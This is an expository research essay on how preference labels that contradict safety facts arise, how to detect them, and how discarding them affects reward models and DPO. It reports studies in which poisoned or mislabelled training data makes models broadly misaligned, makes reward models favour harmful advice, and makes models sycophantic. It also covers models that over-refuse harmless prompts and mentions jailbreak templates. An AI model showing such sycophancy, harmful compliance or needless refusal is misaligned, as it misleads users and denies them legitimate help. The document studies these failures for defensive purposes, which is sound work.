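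Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a training set of 6,000. Broad misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. At 5%, the model passed the behavioural tests, but an internal pattern of activity associated with toxic characters had already strengthened.

The difference between health and code may come more from format than from subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that putting the same content in a different prompt format can greatly change how strongly it misaligns a model, and that datasets of people seeking advice have an especially strong effect. Preference datasets contain many requests for advice.

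Far fewer bad examples are enough to misalign a model when there is no good data to dilute them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 300 examples, had roughly the same effect, but one pass through 1% did not. At the 25% mark, Wang and colleagues' health model had about 1,500 wrong answers and 4,500 correct ones in its training data. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that the good data around the bad examples matters at least as much as the number of bad examples.

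### From imitation to preference labels

These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A contradicting label only ranks one answer above another, which may have a different effect. Wang and colleagues came closer to preference training by using reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. That model also developed broad misbehaviour, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

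In the most direct test, from October 2026, Puri and Prakash (*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*) generated 1,000 comparisons between sound and plausible but harmful advice, all medical or all financial, and marked the harmful answer as chosen every time. They trained two strong open reward models on these pairs and tested them on 799 new pairs in eight fields. Before this training, the reward models never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards they did so in 88% to 98% of pairs. In home and DIY safety, the field closest to the bleach example, one model scored the harmful answer higher every time, although these training pairs covered only medicine or finance.

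When Puri and Prakash trained ordinary language models on the same 1,000 comparisons with DPO, none of 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned. Training models to imitate the harmful answers instead produced misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time. DPO did make one model much more likely to favour harmful advice over sound advice, measured by the probabilities it gave to each, but the model didn't become generally malicious.

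Supervised fine-tuning results therefore seem to exaggerate the danger of contradicting labels under DPO and may understate it for reward models. A standard benchmark might not reveal the damage, since the worst-affected reward model lost only about 5 points overall and 11 on safety. However, every label in this experiment was wrong, and no real dataset comes close to that. After about the first 160 pairs, the reward models still preferred the sound answer at least 90% of the time. Puri and Prakash also did not train a language model against the corrupted reward models, so it is an inference that bad scores would lead to bad answers.

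### Damage in real preference data

Ordinary datasets contain too few contradicting labels to cause such a complete reversal, but even those few can weaken a model's safeguards. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2 with public training data. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO on 378,000 comparisons, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit.

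The researchers ranked the comparisons by how strongly each seemed to push the model in this direction. The top-ranked pairs included some in which the chosen answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused. When they retrained the model without the highest-ranked pairs, it complied with harmful requests less often, so those pairs were at least part of the cause. GPT-4o graded the answers in this dataset against a rubric. Many of the pairs involved crude stories or insults rather than physical danger, so they broke a policy rather than contradicting a fact about harm.

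*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in Dolci, the preference data for the next generation of OLMo. DPO made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. It also made them less likely to refuse harmless ones and raised their general benchmark scores, so a developer who looked only at average quality would have seen an improvement. Ai2 (2026) describes the same trade-off.

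### The case for doing nothing

Leaving the labels alone is still a reasonable starting point. When exactly one answer was safe, raters usually chose it. If they did so as often within every topic as they did overall, a reward model would learn to score the safe answer about 1.5 points higher with HH-RLHF and 3.9 points higher with PKU-SafeRLHF. Preference training can also work despite many other errors. *RLTHF* (2025) identified 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries as probably wrong. DPO on the original labels still beat the starting model on both datasets, though by less than DPO on corrected labels.

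Small clusters of bad labels often have no visible effect either. Bhalla and colleagues found that groups of similar prompts making up about 0.1% of Dolci were often too rare to change the model noticeably. Some damage is easy to repair. After training on 6,000 insecure programs made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment by training it on about 120 secure ones. Discarding or reversing labels can introduce new errors, so developers should adopt a treatment only if it gives better results than leaving the dataset untreated.

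But most of this evidence concerns average performance, and a model can improve on average while getting worse on one dangerous topic. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the researchers expected DPO on Dolci to make a model more sycophantic, but general tests showed almost no change. The model had nevertheless started praising users who sent it pseudo-profound nonsense about physics, which it had previously answered neutrally and factually. A developer who leaves contradicting labels in place therefore needs to test the topics where those labels cluster, since an overall score can easily miss problems there.

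## When a rater and a rule disagree, which is more likely to be wrong?

The answer depends mostly on how common contradicting labels are. If they are as rare as the counts in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF suggest, a checker that wrongly flags only 3% of the pairs without a contradiction will still be wrong about most of the labels it flags. But on a topic where many raters share a misconception, nearly every flag may be right. Expert review alone doesn't resolve the disagreement, because experts have a mixed record when they overrule warnings in medicine and a poor one when they overrule risk scores in criminal justice.

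### What a flag is worth

A checker flags a label when it classifies the chosen answer as unsafe and the rejected one as safe. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and 200 of the labels (2%) actually contradict a safety fact. Suppose also that the checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800. It then makes 180 correct flags and 294 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 180 out of 474, or 38%.

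| Share of labels that contradict | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (about the PKU-SafeRLHF rate) | 27 | 299 | 3 | 8% |
| 2% (about the HH-RLHF rate) | 180 | 294 | 20 | 38% |
| 10% | 900 | 270 | 100 | 77% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. Only the number of contradicting labels available to find has changed. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step:

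odds that a flag is right = odds before checking × (0.90 / 0.03)

A flag from this checker multiplies the odds that a label contradicts a known safety fact by 30. That is strong evidence, but at a 2% base rate it raises the odds only from 1:49 to about 0.6:1. Flags are right more often than wrong only when more than about 3.2% of labels contradict a safety fact. At the 2% rate, a developer who reversed every flagged label would correct 180 labels and introduce 294 errors.

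The usual cause of a wrong flag depends on the dataset's mix of safe and unsafe answers. Most pairs in HH-RLHF have two safe answers, so a wrong flag there usually means the checker marked a harmless chosen answer as unsafe. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have two unsafe answers, so a wrong flag usually means the checker marked a harmful rejected answer as safe. The model judge that Kumar and colleagues used erred almost entirely by marking unsafe answers as safe, so its flags would be less trustworthy in datasets like PKU-SafeRLHF.

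Base rates also vary by topic. In the 50 pairs about mixing cleaning products, raters preferred the dangerous tip 30 times. The same checker would correctly flag 27 of those 30 labels and wrongly flag fewer than one of the other 20, a precision of about 98%. An isolated flag is therefore weak evidence against the rater, but a high rate of flags on one topic is much stronger evidence.

However, the calculation assumes that the checker's 3% of wrong flags are spread evenly over topics. A bad rule misjudges the same kind of answer every time, so its wrong flags form a dense cluster. From the counts alone, a developer can't tell whether most raters are ignorant about a topic or the rule is mistaken about it. Telling which requires information that comes from neither the raters nor the rule.

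### Gold questions

Companies that pay crowds of people to label data have worked on measuring rater error for decades. Their simplest tool is the gold question, an item with a known answer that they mix in with the ordinary ones. A rater's score on these questions estimates how often that rater is wrong elsewhere.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions a rater sees should be the square root of the number of labels they provide. Someone who gives 900 labels would see 30 gold questions. A rater who errs 10% of the time would get about three of them wrong, and one who errs 30% of the time about nine, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. The pool of gold questions has to be larger than the number each rater sees, because raters notice repeated questions and warn each other.

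Attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, are a cheaper way to test raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that raters easily recognise these checks, so they can pass them all and still do the real task badly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared attention checks with real comparisons as gold questions, using preference data and 90 people recruited online. Raters who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the remaining items than raters who missed at least one. The gap was wider when the gold questions were real comparisons than when they were instructions to pick a given option.

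Liu and colleagues also modelled raters who know that a bonus depends on the test. A sensible rater then cuts effort until they are only just likely to pass. Because raters adapt in this way, the uncertainty about who passes shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, rather than exponentially, as it would if effort were fixed. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions that have certain answers and look like all the others.

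Their method of finding gold questions needs care when safety is at stake. They take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident and suggest that experts then filter them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on the most confident tenth of pairs. But a reward model's confidence comes from raters' labels. If nearly everyone in its training data had preferred the fluent bleach tip, the pair would qualify as a gold question with the dangerous answer marked correct, and only raters who knew some chemistry would fail it. Gold questions about safety should instead start from a known fact, with an expert writing one answer that breaks the constraint and one that respects it, and making the dangerous one at least as well written. Since a rater can get 29 general questions right without having heard of chloramine,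 the gold questions also have to cover the safety topics that matter.

### Asking more people, or the same person twice

Asking a rater the same question again catches slips. Repeating every question is expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so developers can't screen for it when they hire. They concede that a rater who consistently misreads the instructions will pass any test of consistency.

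Asking several raters and taking the majority catches slips too, provided that the raters err independently. Three raters who are each wrong 30% of the time outvote the truth when all three are wrong or exactly two are:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

So the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With five raters the figure falls to 16%, and with nine to 10%.

Now suppose that 60% of the population prefers the dangerous tip, as in case B of the bleach example. The majority of three raters drawn from it will be wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of nine will be wrong 73% of the time. If all the raters learned the same false rule from the same place, so that they are right or wrong together, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than one.

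Most real panels fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here n is the number of raters and γ is the correlation between their errors. As n grows, the result approaches 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.1, a panel of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent raters.

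Language models used as raters are much more closely correlated than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available models were equivalent to 3.51 votes, even when they were unanimous, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training didn't explain away the shared errors. In a test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right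 on 98.4% of the questions.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Majority voting gives a careful rater and a careless one the same say. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers, and it is still the standard one. Suppose several raters have each said which answer in a pair is safer. The method alternates between two steps:

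1. Estimate the truth. For each pair, multiply together the chances that these raters would have given these labels if answer A were the safer one, and weight the product by how often A is safer overall. Do the same for answer B. The two products, rescaled to sum to one, are the probabilities that each answer is the safer.
2. Estimate the raters. Treat those probabilities as the truth and count how often each rater departed from it, separately for each kind of mistake.

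The first round usually starts from the majority vote, and the steps repeat until the numbers barely change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters label the same items and each seems to have their own bias.

Weighting raters by their estimated error rates can overturn a majority. Suppose one rater has an estimated error rate of 10%, two others have 40%, and either answer is equally likely to be the safer one before we see the labels. The more accurate rater picks the plain bleach answer, and the other two pick the fluent one. If the plain answer is safer, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the fluent answer is safer, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The plain answer is therefore four times as likely as the fluent one to be safer, even though it lost the vote two to one.

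Estimating raters' reliability without an answer key requires the labels to supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Each rater has two error rates, one for pairs in which A is safer and one for pairs in which B is, and the share of pairs in which A is safer is also unknown. Three raters therefore give seven unknowns. Their joint labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so they supply seven independent numbers. Two raters give five unknowns but only three independent numbers. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove that two raters are enough if some score sorts the pairs into two groups that differ in how often A is safer, which gives six unknowns and six independent numbers. Either way, an outside assumption is needed, such as that raters are usually right, because the data would look the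 same if they were usually wrong.

All of this assumes that raters err independently given the true answer, and a shared misconception breaks that assumption. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) notes that in models of this family, a reliable annotator is one who agrees with the consensus. If a shared false belief leads most raters to the wrong answer on 60 of 100 pairs about household chemicals, a chemist who gets all 100 right agrees with the majority on only 40. The method initially estimates the chemist's error rate at 60%, then counts the chemist's vote as mild evidence for the opposite answer. A variant called GLAD, which also estimates how hard each item is, has the same problem because it can't distinguish an item that nearly everyone gets wrong from an easy item with the opposite answer.

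The remedy is to establish some of the answers independently. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process video and sound, did this by holding the labels of a trusted gold-standard subset fixed. It used each rater's record on that subset as the starting estimate of their errors, and set its statistical method to treat in-house experts as if each already had a strong record. The same approach could work for preference data, with expert-written pairs about safety facts as the fixed labels. The method would then apply the experts' knowledge to many more labels than they could check by hand, but it would also spread any mistakes they made.

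### How well do experts overrule?

Three fields outside AI have measured what happens when an expert replaces a verdict, and their results differ a great deal.

The most favourable evidence comes from diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed until they reached consensus, a process called adjudication. Each specialist alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were moderate or worse by that consensus. Taking the majority grade raised this to 88.1%, about as much as one would expect if the specialists had missed cases independently, and they found the remaining 11.9% through discussion.

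The consensus came from the same three people, so the study can show only that they changed their minds in its favour, not that it was correct. But many of the changes had causes that could be checked. When Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority verdict of three general ophthalmologists, they traced 36% of the disagreements to tiny swellings in blood vessels that the ophthalmologists had missed, and 20% to artifacts such as dust on the lens. The discussions also exposed a disagreement about the rule itself, which voting would not have revealed. Some of the specialists had been counting a sign of swelling anywhere within two disc diameters (a unit of distance on the retina), when the protocol specified one.

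Doctors have a more mixed record when they overrule drug-safety alerts, the warnings that prescribing software displays when someone orders a risky drug or dose. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists or doctors later compared the overrides with patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The figure depended heavily on the type of alert:

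| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Age-related | 14.3–57% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

Two of the studies had very different results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode the most drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, so even the heaviest overriders were usually right. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for people with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. All five studies in the review that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to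 more adverse drug effects. However, reviewers who check overrides against a guideline may be relying on the rule in dispute, which would bias the figures against the clinicians.

Overrides do worst in criminal justice. Probation and prison services in several countries score people on their risk of reoffending, and let staff change the risk level if they think it is wrong. Researchers measure accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't; random guessing would give 0.5. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight scoring tools. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the AUC for those cases fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it.

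Individual studies have found the same thing. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) used the records of 40,539 people in Ontario and found that staff changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases and raised it in 94.1% of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2021) cite a sample of 38,689 in which the AUC was 0.740 for the score and 0.456 for the override, slightly worse than chance. They also cite a study in which overrides helped, but it included only 19 of them. Their review of the literature suggests that staff tend to override scores next to a cut-off and to give weight to factors that don't predict reoffending. Some overrides may only appear wrong, because staff who raise a person's risk level often want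 closer supervision for that person, which may prevent the offence.

One plausible reason experts do well with retinas and badly with offenders is that the retina specialists could point to visible evidence. A colleague could show them a missed swelling in the photograph, and two others had to agree that it was there. A doctor who overrides an alert may know that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years, which the software didn't take into account. A probation officer who raises a score often adds only an impression, and nobody challenges it at the time. An expert who wants to overrule a rater or a rule about bleach should be able to name a fact that the rater missed or the rule didn't account for.

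### How a rule goes wrong

Sometimes experts revise the fact itself. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergy until the age of three. Kusari, Han and Eichenfield (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*, note that the advice rested on expert consensus, not clinical evidence, and that European guidelines from 1999 had recommended avoidance only until five months. The reasoning was that avoidance could do no harm, so even a small possible benefit would justify it.

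Researchers began to doubt that avoiding peanut protected children when they noticed that peanut allergy was far more common among Jewish children in Britain, who rarely ate peanut early, than among Jewish children in Israel, who often ate a peanut snack as one of their first solid foods. The LEAP trial then randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until the age of five. Among those with no reaction to a skin test at the start, 1.9% of the peanut eaters and 13.7% of the avoiders developed the allergy. Among those with a mild reaction, the figures were 10.3% and 35.3%. Avoidance had been causing the allergy in some of the children it was meant to protect.

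According to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*, the Academy published a report in 2008 that found no convincing evidence for the delay but gave no further guidance. The trial appeared in 2015 and new national guidelines in 2017, so the old rule went roughly nine years without support or a replacement. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*, the 2017 document, estimates that peanut allergy among American children rose from 0.4% in 1999 to about 2% in 2010, though many other things also changed in those years.

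In October 2025 Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that the share of children diagnosed with peanut allergy in a large network of clinics had fallen from 0.79% to 0.45% since the reversal. The drop may have other causes. The allergist Hugh Sampson pointed out in Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) that two larger and more rigorous studies in Australia and Sweden found no significant fall after similar changes. The randomised trial is stronger evidence that the old advice was wrong.

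A preference label that contradicts a safety rule can agree with it once the rule is revised. A label that prefers introducing peanut to a high-risk infant at six months contradicts the 2000 advice, but under the 2017 guidelines the contradicting label may be the one that prefers avoidance. A checker built on the older rule would have flagged the better answers with high confidence and in a dense cluster. The ban on mixing bleach and ammonia is much less likely to be reversed, because it rests on a reaction that anyone can reproduce in a laboratory.

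A rule can also be right and still not apply. Clinicians often record reasons of this kind for overriding alerts. The patient's drug list was out of date, the patient never had the recorded allergy, or two drugs that interact when swallowed were unlikely to interact by the route the doctor had chosen. Many of the justified kidney overrides were for patients whose readings had only temporarily dipped below the threshold. The current peanut advice also has limits. Kusari and colleagues stress that an infant with a strong skin reaction should see a specialist before eating any peanut. In the bleach example, a checker that has shortened the rule to "never mix bleach with anything" will flag ordinary instructions to dilute bleach with water.

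In the third kind of error, a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. A pupil who asks why bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas uses the same words as someone who wants to make it, and a programmer who asks how to kill a child process only wants to stop a program. If one answer explains and the other refuses, most raters will choose the explanation. A checker that reacts to such words then marks the explanation unsafe and the refusal safe, so it flags the rater's correct label as contradicting the safety rule. Since people dislike refusals and most of their requests are harmless, such pairs could account for a large share of the wrong flags in chat data, though no published count seems to exist.

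### Who may overrule whom

The evidence suggests a procedure that never changes a label based on a single verdict, whether from the rater, the rule or the expert.

Resolving a disagreement starts with a second review by someone who knows the subject and sees neither the label nor the checker's verdict. If this reviewer were no better than the illustrative checker but made independent mistakes, they would confirm 162 of the 180 right flags and only about 9 of the 294 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 38% to 95%, but the reviewer would miss 18 contradicting labels that the checker had caught. The whole gain depends on the reviewer's mistakes being independent of the checker's. A reviewer who sees the flag first will tend to agree with it, and a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first. The work is manageable because the reviewer reads only the 474 flagged pairs, not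 all 10,000. Krause and colleagues also limited adjudication to a small share of their data. They trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used adjudication only for a few thousand images that served to tune and test it.

The reviewer's queue should include a few unflagged pairs, so that reviewers can't assume every pair they see contradicts a rule. But these pairs won't reveal much about what the checker misses, because only 20 of the 9,526 unflagged pairs contradict a rule. A random sample of 200 would contain none of those 20 about two times in three. A better test is to add pairs that an expert has written to break a rule.

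If two blind reviewers disagree, they should discuss the pair and settle it by pointing to something in the answers or the evidence. They only need to decide whether the answer breaks the constraint. A chemist can overrule a rater on whether a tip releases toxic gas, but has no special authority over which answer reads better, so the rater's choice stands as a record of preference whatever the reviewers decide about safety.

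Each decision then needs a record. For the bleach pair it might look like this:

| What to keep | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | The rater preferred the fluent answer | Shows later whether the override was an improvement |
| Checker's verdict, with rule and version | Chosen answer unsafe under "no bleach with ammonia", version 3 | Finds every label that depends on this rule |
| Basis, scope and date of the rule | Known chemical reaction; household cleaning; checked June 2026 | Separates firm rules from provisional ones |
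| Blind verdicts | Two reviewers, both "unsafe" | Measures how often reviewers agree before they talk |
| Reason | "Step 2 produces chloramine gas in a closed room" | Forces the reviewer to name a fact |

Keeping the original label matters most, because a developer who overwrites preference labels can't check later whether the overrides made them worse. Researchers could discover that staff overrides made criminal-risk scores worse only because the files contained both the original score and the level that staff had substituted for it.

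Reasons are also useful in aggregate. Poly and colleagues propose that hospitals first revise the alerts that are usually overridden appropriately, such as those for drug allergies and duplicate prescriptions. A developer can similarly count how often reviewers reject each rule's flags. If they reject most of the flags from one rule and few from the others, that rule probably needs rewriting, and the raters' repeated disagreement was the first sign of the problem. This count is useful only if reviewers give real reasons. Many overrides in the hospital records are marked "other" with no explanation, so nobody can learn from them.

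Recording a date and version number for each rule makes it easier to correct labels when the rule changes. When the peanut advice changed, a developer with versioned rules could have found every label the old version had flagged, restored the original preferences and checked those pairs against the new version. Rules based on expert consensus, as the peanut rule was, need regular checks against the literature, while rules that follow from basic chemistry need checking less often.

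## What does discarding the labels do?

Discarding contradicting labels tends to make a model safer. But because it removes only labels that disagree with the checker, it also makes the model more certain of the checker's verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. It also removes more of the hard cases than of the easy ones. In the two experiments that come closest to testing it, removing 2% to 4% of the training pairs improved safety scores. In one of them, though, changing a training setting achieved similar safety with a similar loss of helpfulness.

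### From Llama 2 to later pipelines

The clearest precedent is Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues left out the contradicting labels because they believed people would prefer the safer answer anyway, but in each excluded pair a rater had preferred the unsafe one. These labels were mistakes, and probably too few to matter, if the belief was right; otherwise, Meta deleted evidence against it. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were excluded or compare models trained with and without them. The published shares of the other three kinds of pair add up to 100%, so they describe only the remaining data. In 18% of that data, the rater chose a safe answer over an unsafe one. If Meta's raters chose the unsafe answer as often as those in PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF did, Meta dropped between about 0.4 and 4 pairs for every 100 it kept. The lower figure is more plausible because Meta's raters were judging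 safety.

The exclusion also covered only part of the training data. Meta collected safety marks only for its safety comparisons, so it couldn't apply the filter to its helpfulness comparisons. Meta also trained its safety reward model on Anthropic's "harmless" data, which lacked those marks.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes Meta's statement that it used all its preference data for Llama 3's reward model except pairs with similar responses. On that description, Meta kept contradicting labels. For the DPO stage, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding adversarial prompts and "borderline" prompts that resemble them, and experimenting with the proportions to balance unsafe answers against false refusals.

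*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a stricter filter. It discards pairs whose chosen answer fails an absolute safety threshold and pairs whose two answers have similar risk scores. Kumar and colleagues filtered even more strictly when they built PiKacHHU, keeping 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. By the earlier calculation, only about 1,050 of the 81,909 pairs they removed had contradicting labels. Every model they compared was trained on the filtered data, so their results don't show whether the filtering helped.

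*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an Nvidia model, avoids the problem by fixing the labels in advance. The developers pair a safe answer with an unsafe one for each harmful prompt, and a normal answer with an over-refusal for each harmless prompt. They always mark the safe or normal answer as chosen. Raters don't make that choice, so they can't contradict the safety constraint.

### Deleting votes from one side

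Discarding sets both coefficients in the formula for the treatments to zero. That leaves 700 votes in case A of the bleach example and 400 in case B, all for the safe answer. The loss on S such votes is −S ln σ(gap), which keeps falling as the gap grows. A model that already gives the safe answer a 99% chance of winning can still lower its loss by moving to 99.9%, so no finite gap minimizes the loss on these votes alone.

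What stops the growth is regularisation, which covers any part of training that holds a model back, such as a penalty on large weights or an early end to training. A simple stand-in is to add (λ/2) × gap² to the total loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best gap then solves

S / (1 + e^gap) = λ × gap

| | All labels, no penalty | Contradicting labels discarded, λ = 1 | Contradicting labels discarded, λ = 10 |
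|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.85 | 4.95 | 3.08 |
| Case B | −0.41 | 4.48 | 2.65 |

With all the labels kept, even the stronger penalty would move the gap by less than 0.05. After discarding, the gap depends mainly on the penalty, and the difference between the two cases largely disappears. Although most raters in case B preferred the dangerous tip, the fitted model now gives the safe answer a 99% chance of winning at λ = 1, about the same as in case A.

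The same happens in DPO when every remaining label favours the safe answer. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the dangerous tip approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The β setting is supposed to keep the model close to its reference, but it no longer determines where training would end up.

Discarding works well for bleach and ammonia. It corrects case B, which adding raters from the same population could not do. But it can cause over-refusal when the checker is wrong. If 900 of 1,000 raters prefer explaining the chemistry of the toxic gas to the pupil over refusing, the explanation leads by 2.2 points when every label is used. If the checker wrongly marks the explanation as unsafe, discarding deletes those 900 votes and leaves 100 for the refusal, which then leads by 3.4 points at λ = 1. OpenAI has also traced over-refusal to unbalanced safety data.

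Scattered errors by the checker do much less damage. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons and 200 contradicting labels, the checker flagged 180 of them and 294 others. Discarding everything it flagged would remove most of the contradicting labels and only 3% of the rest. A developer with plenty of data can easily do without those 294 labels, provided they don't all concern the same kind of question.

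One way to delete labels without taking sides is to drop every comparison between a safe and an unsafe answer on the topic, whichever answer the rater preferred. No votes then remain in either case of the bleach example, so the model's scores for the two tips depend on what it learned from other topics and from its earlier training. This also throws away the labels that were right, 700 in one case and 400 in the other.

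### Losing the hard cases

Raters most often contradict known safety facts when the violation is hard to see or the dangerous answer is persuasive, so discarding the contradicting labels removes a larger share of those pairs than of others.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons between a safe and an unsafe cleaning tip, 900 of the unsafe tips openly recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, and raters choose them 5% of the time. The other 100 recommend adding a splash of glass cleaner to the bleach, without mentioning that some glass cleaners contain ammonia, and raters choose them 60% of the time.

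| | Before | Discarded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious danger | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Hidden danger | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Discarding the labels cuts the share of comparisons that involve hidden dangers from 10% to 4.5%. Those comparisons were probably the most useful to the model, since it has likely learned about the obvious danger from its initial training on text.

Discarding also leaves only pairs in which the rater preferred the safe answer, so the qualities raters find appealing tend to coincide with safety. A reward model could fit many of these pairs by scoring clarity or confidence and learn little chemistry. Discarding removes the pairs that could correct this, in which the more appealing answer is the dangerous one. Discarding such a pair is still better than training on it with the dangerous answer marked as chosen, but the model doesn't learn from it that safety should outweigh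 appeal.

Results for Llama 2 suggest that a reward model can still be weak on close calls after such a filter. On Meta's safety test data, its safety reward model agreed with 94.3% of labels when the rater had called the chosen answer "significantly better", but with only 55.3% when the rater had called it "negligibly better" or was unsure. These categories record the strength of the rater's preference, which is only a rough guide to how well hidden a danger was. Some of the disagreement must also come from the raters.

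A filter that also requires a wide safety margin, like the one in *Patching LLM Like Software*, removes even more of the subtle pairs, and generating new pairs doesn't necessarily replace them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* obtained unsafe answers by using jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and by prompting models directly and keeping the answers that a safety classifier flagged. These methods seem more likely to produce open compliance with a harmful request than a friendly cleaning tip with a mistake in it.

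### Experiments with deletion

Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*. To filter the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, they used a classifier, MD-Judge, to estimate the probability that each answer was safe. They removed a pair if the rejected answer's probability exceeded the chosen answer's by more than 0.25, which eliminated 577 of 26,872 pairs, or 2.1%. This is higher than the 0.3% found earlier for the same dataset, partly because the judge was different and partly because two answers can differ by more than 0.25 even when both are classified as safe or both as unsafe.

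They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety, on either the full or the cleaned safety data. They focused on adult content, where existing models did worst. At the same settings, training on the cleaned data produced a significantly safer model. The result held with a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, so the gain didn't just reflect the judge that had filtered the data.

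But the advantage mostly disappeared when Tran and colleagues also considered helpfulness. They varied the length of training and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, then plotted each resulting model's safety against its helpfulness. Models trained on the full data typically fell on the same trade-off curve as models trained on the cleaned data. A developer could therefore reach a similar balance of safety and helpfulness by keeping all the labels and weakening the penalty.

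One possible explanation is that scores enter through the factor e^(r/β), so doubling a score gap has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β. If deleting contradicting labels mainly widens the gaps between safe and unsafe answers, it should have much the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Over-refusal was also hard to remove. After safety training, the models in this study gave higher probability to words such as "no", "sorry" and "cannot", even when the prompt was a string of random words. Discarding training answers that began with such words didn't remove the bias.

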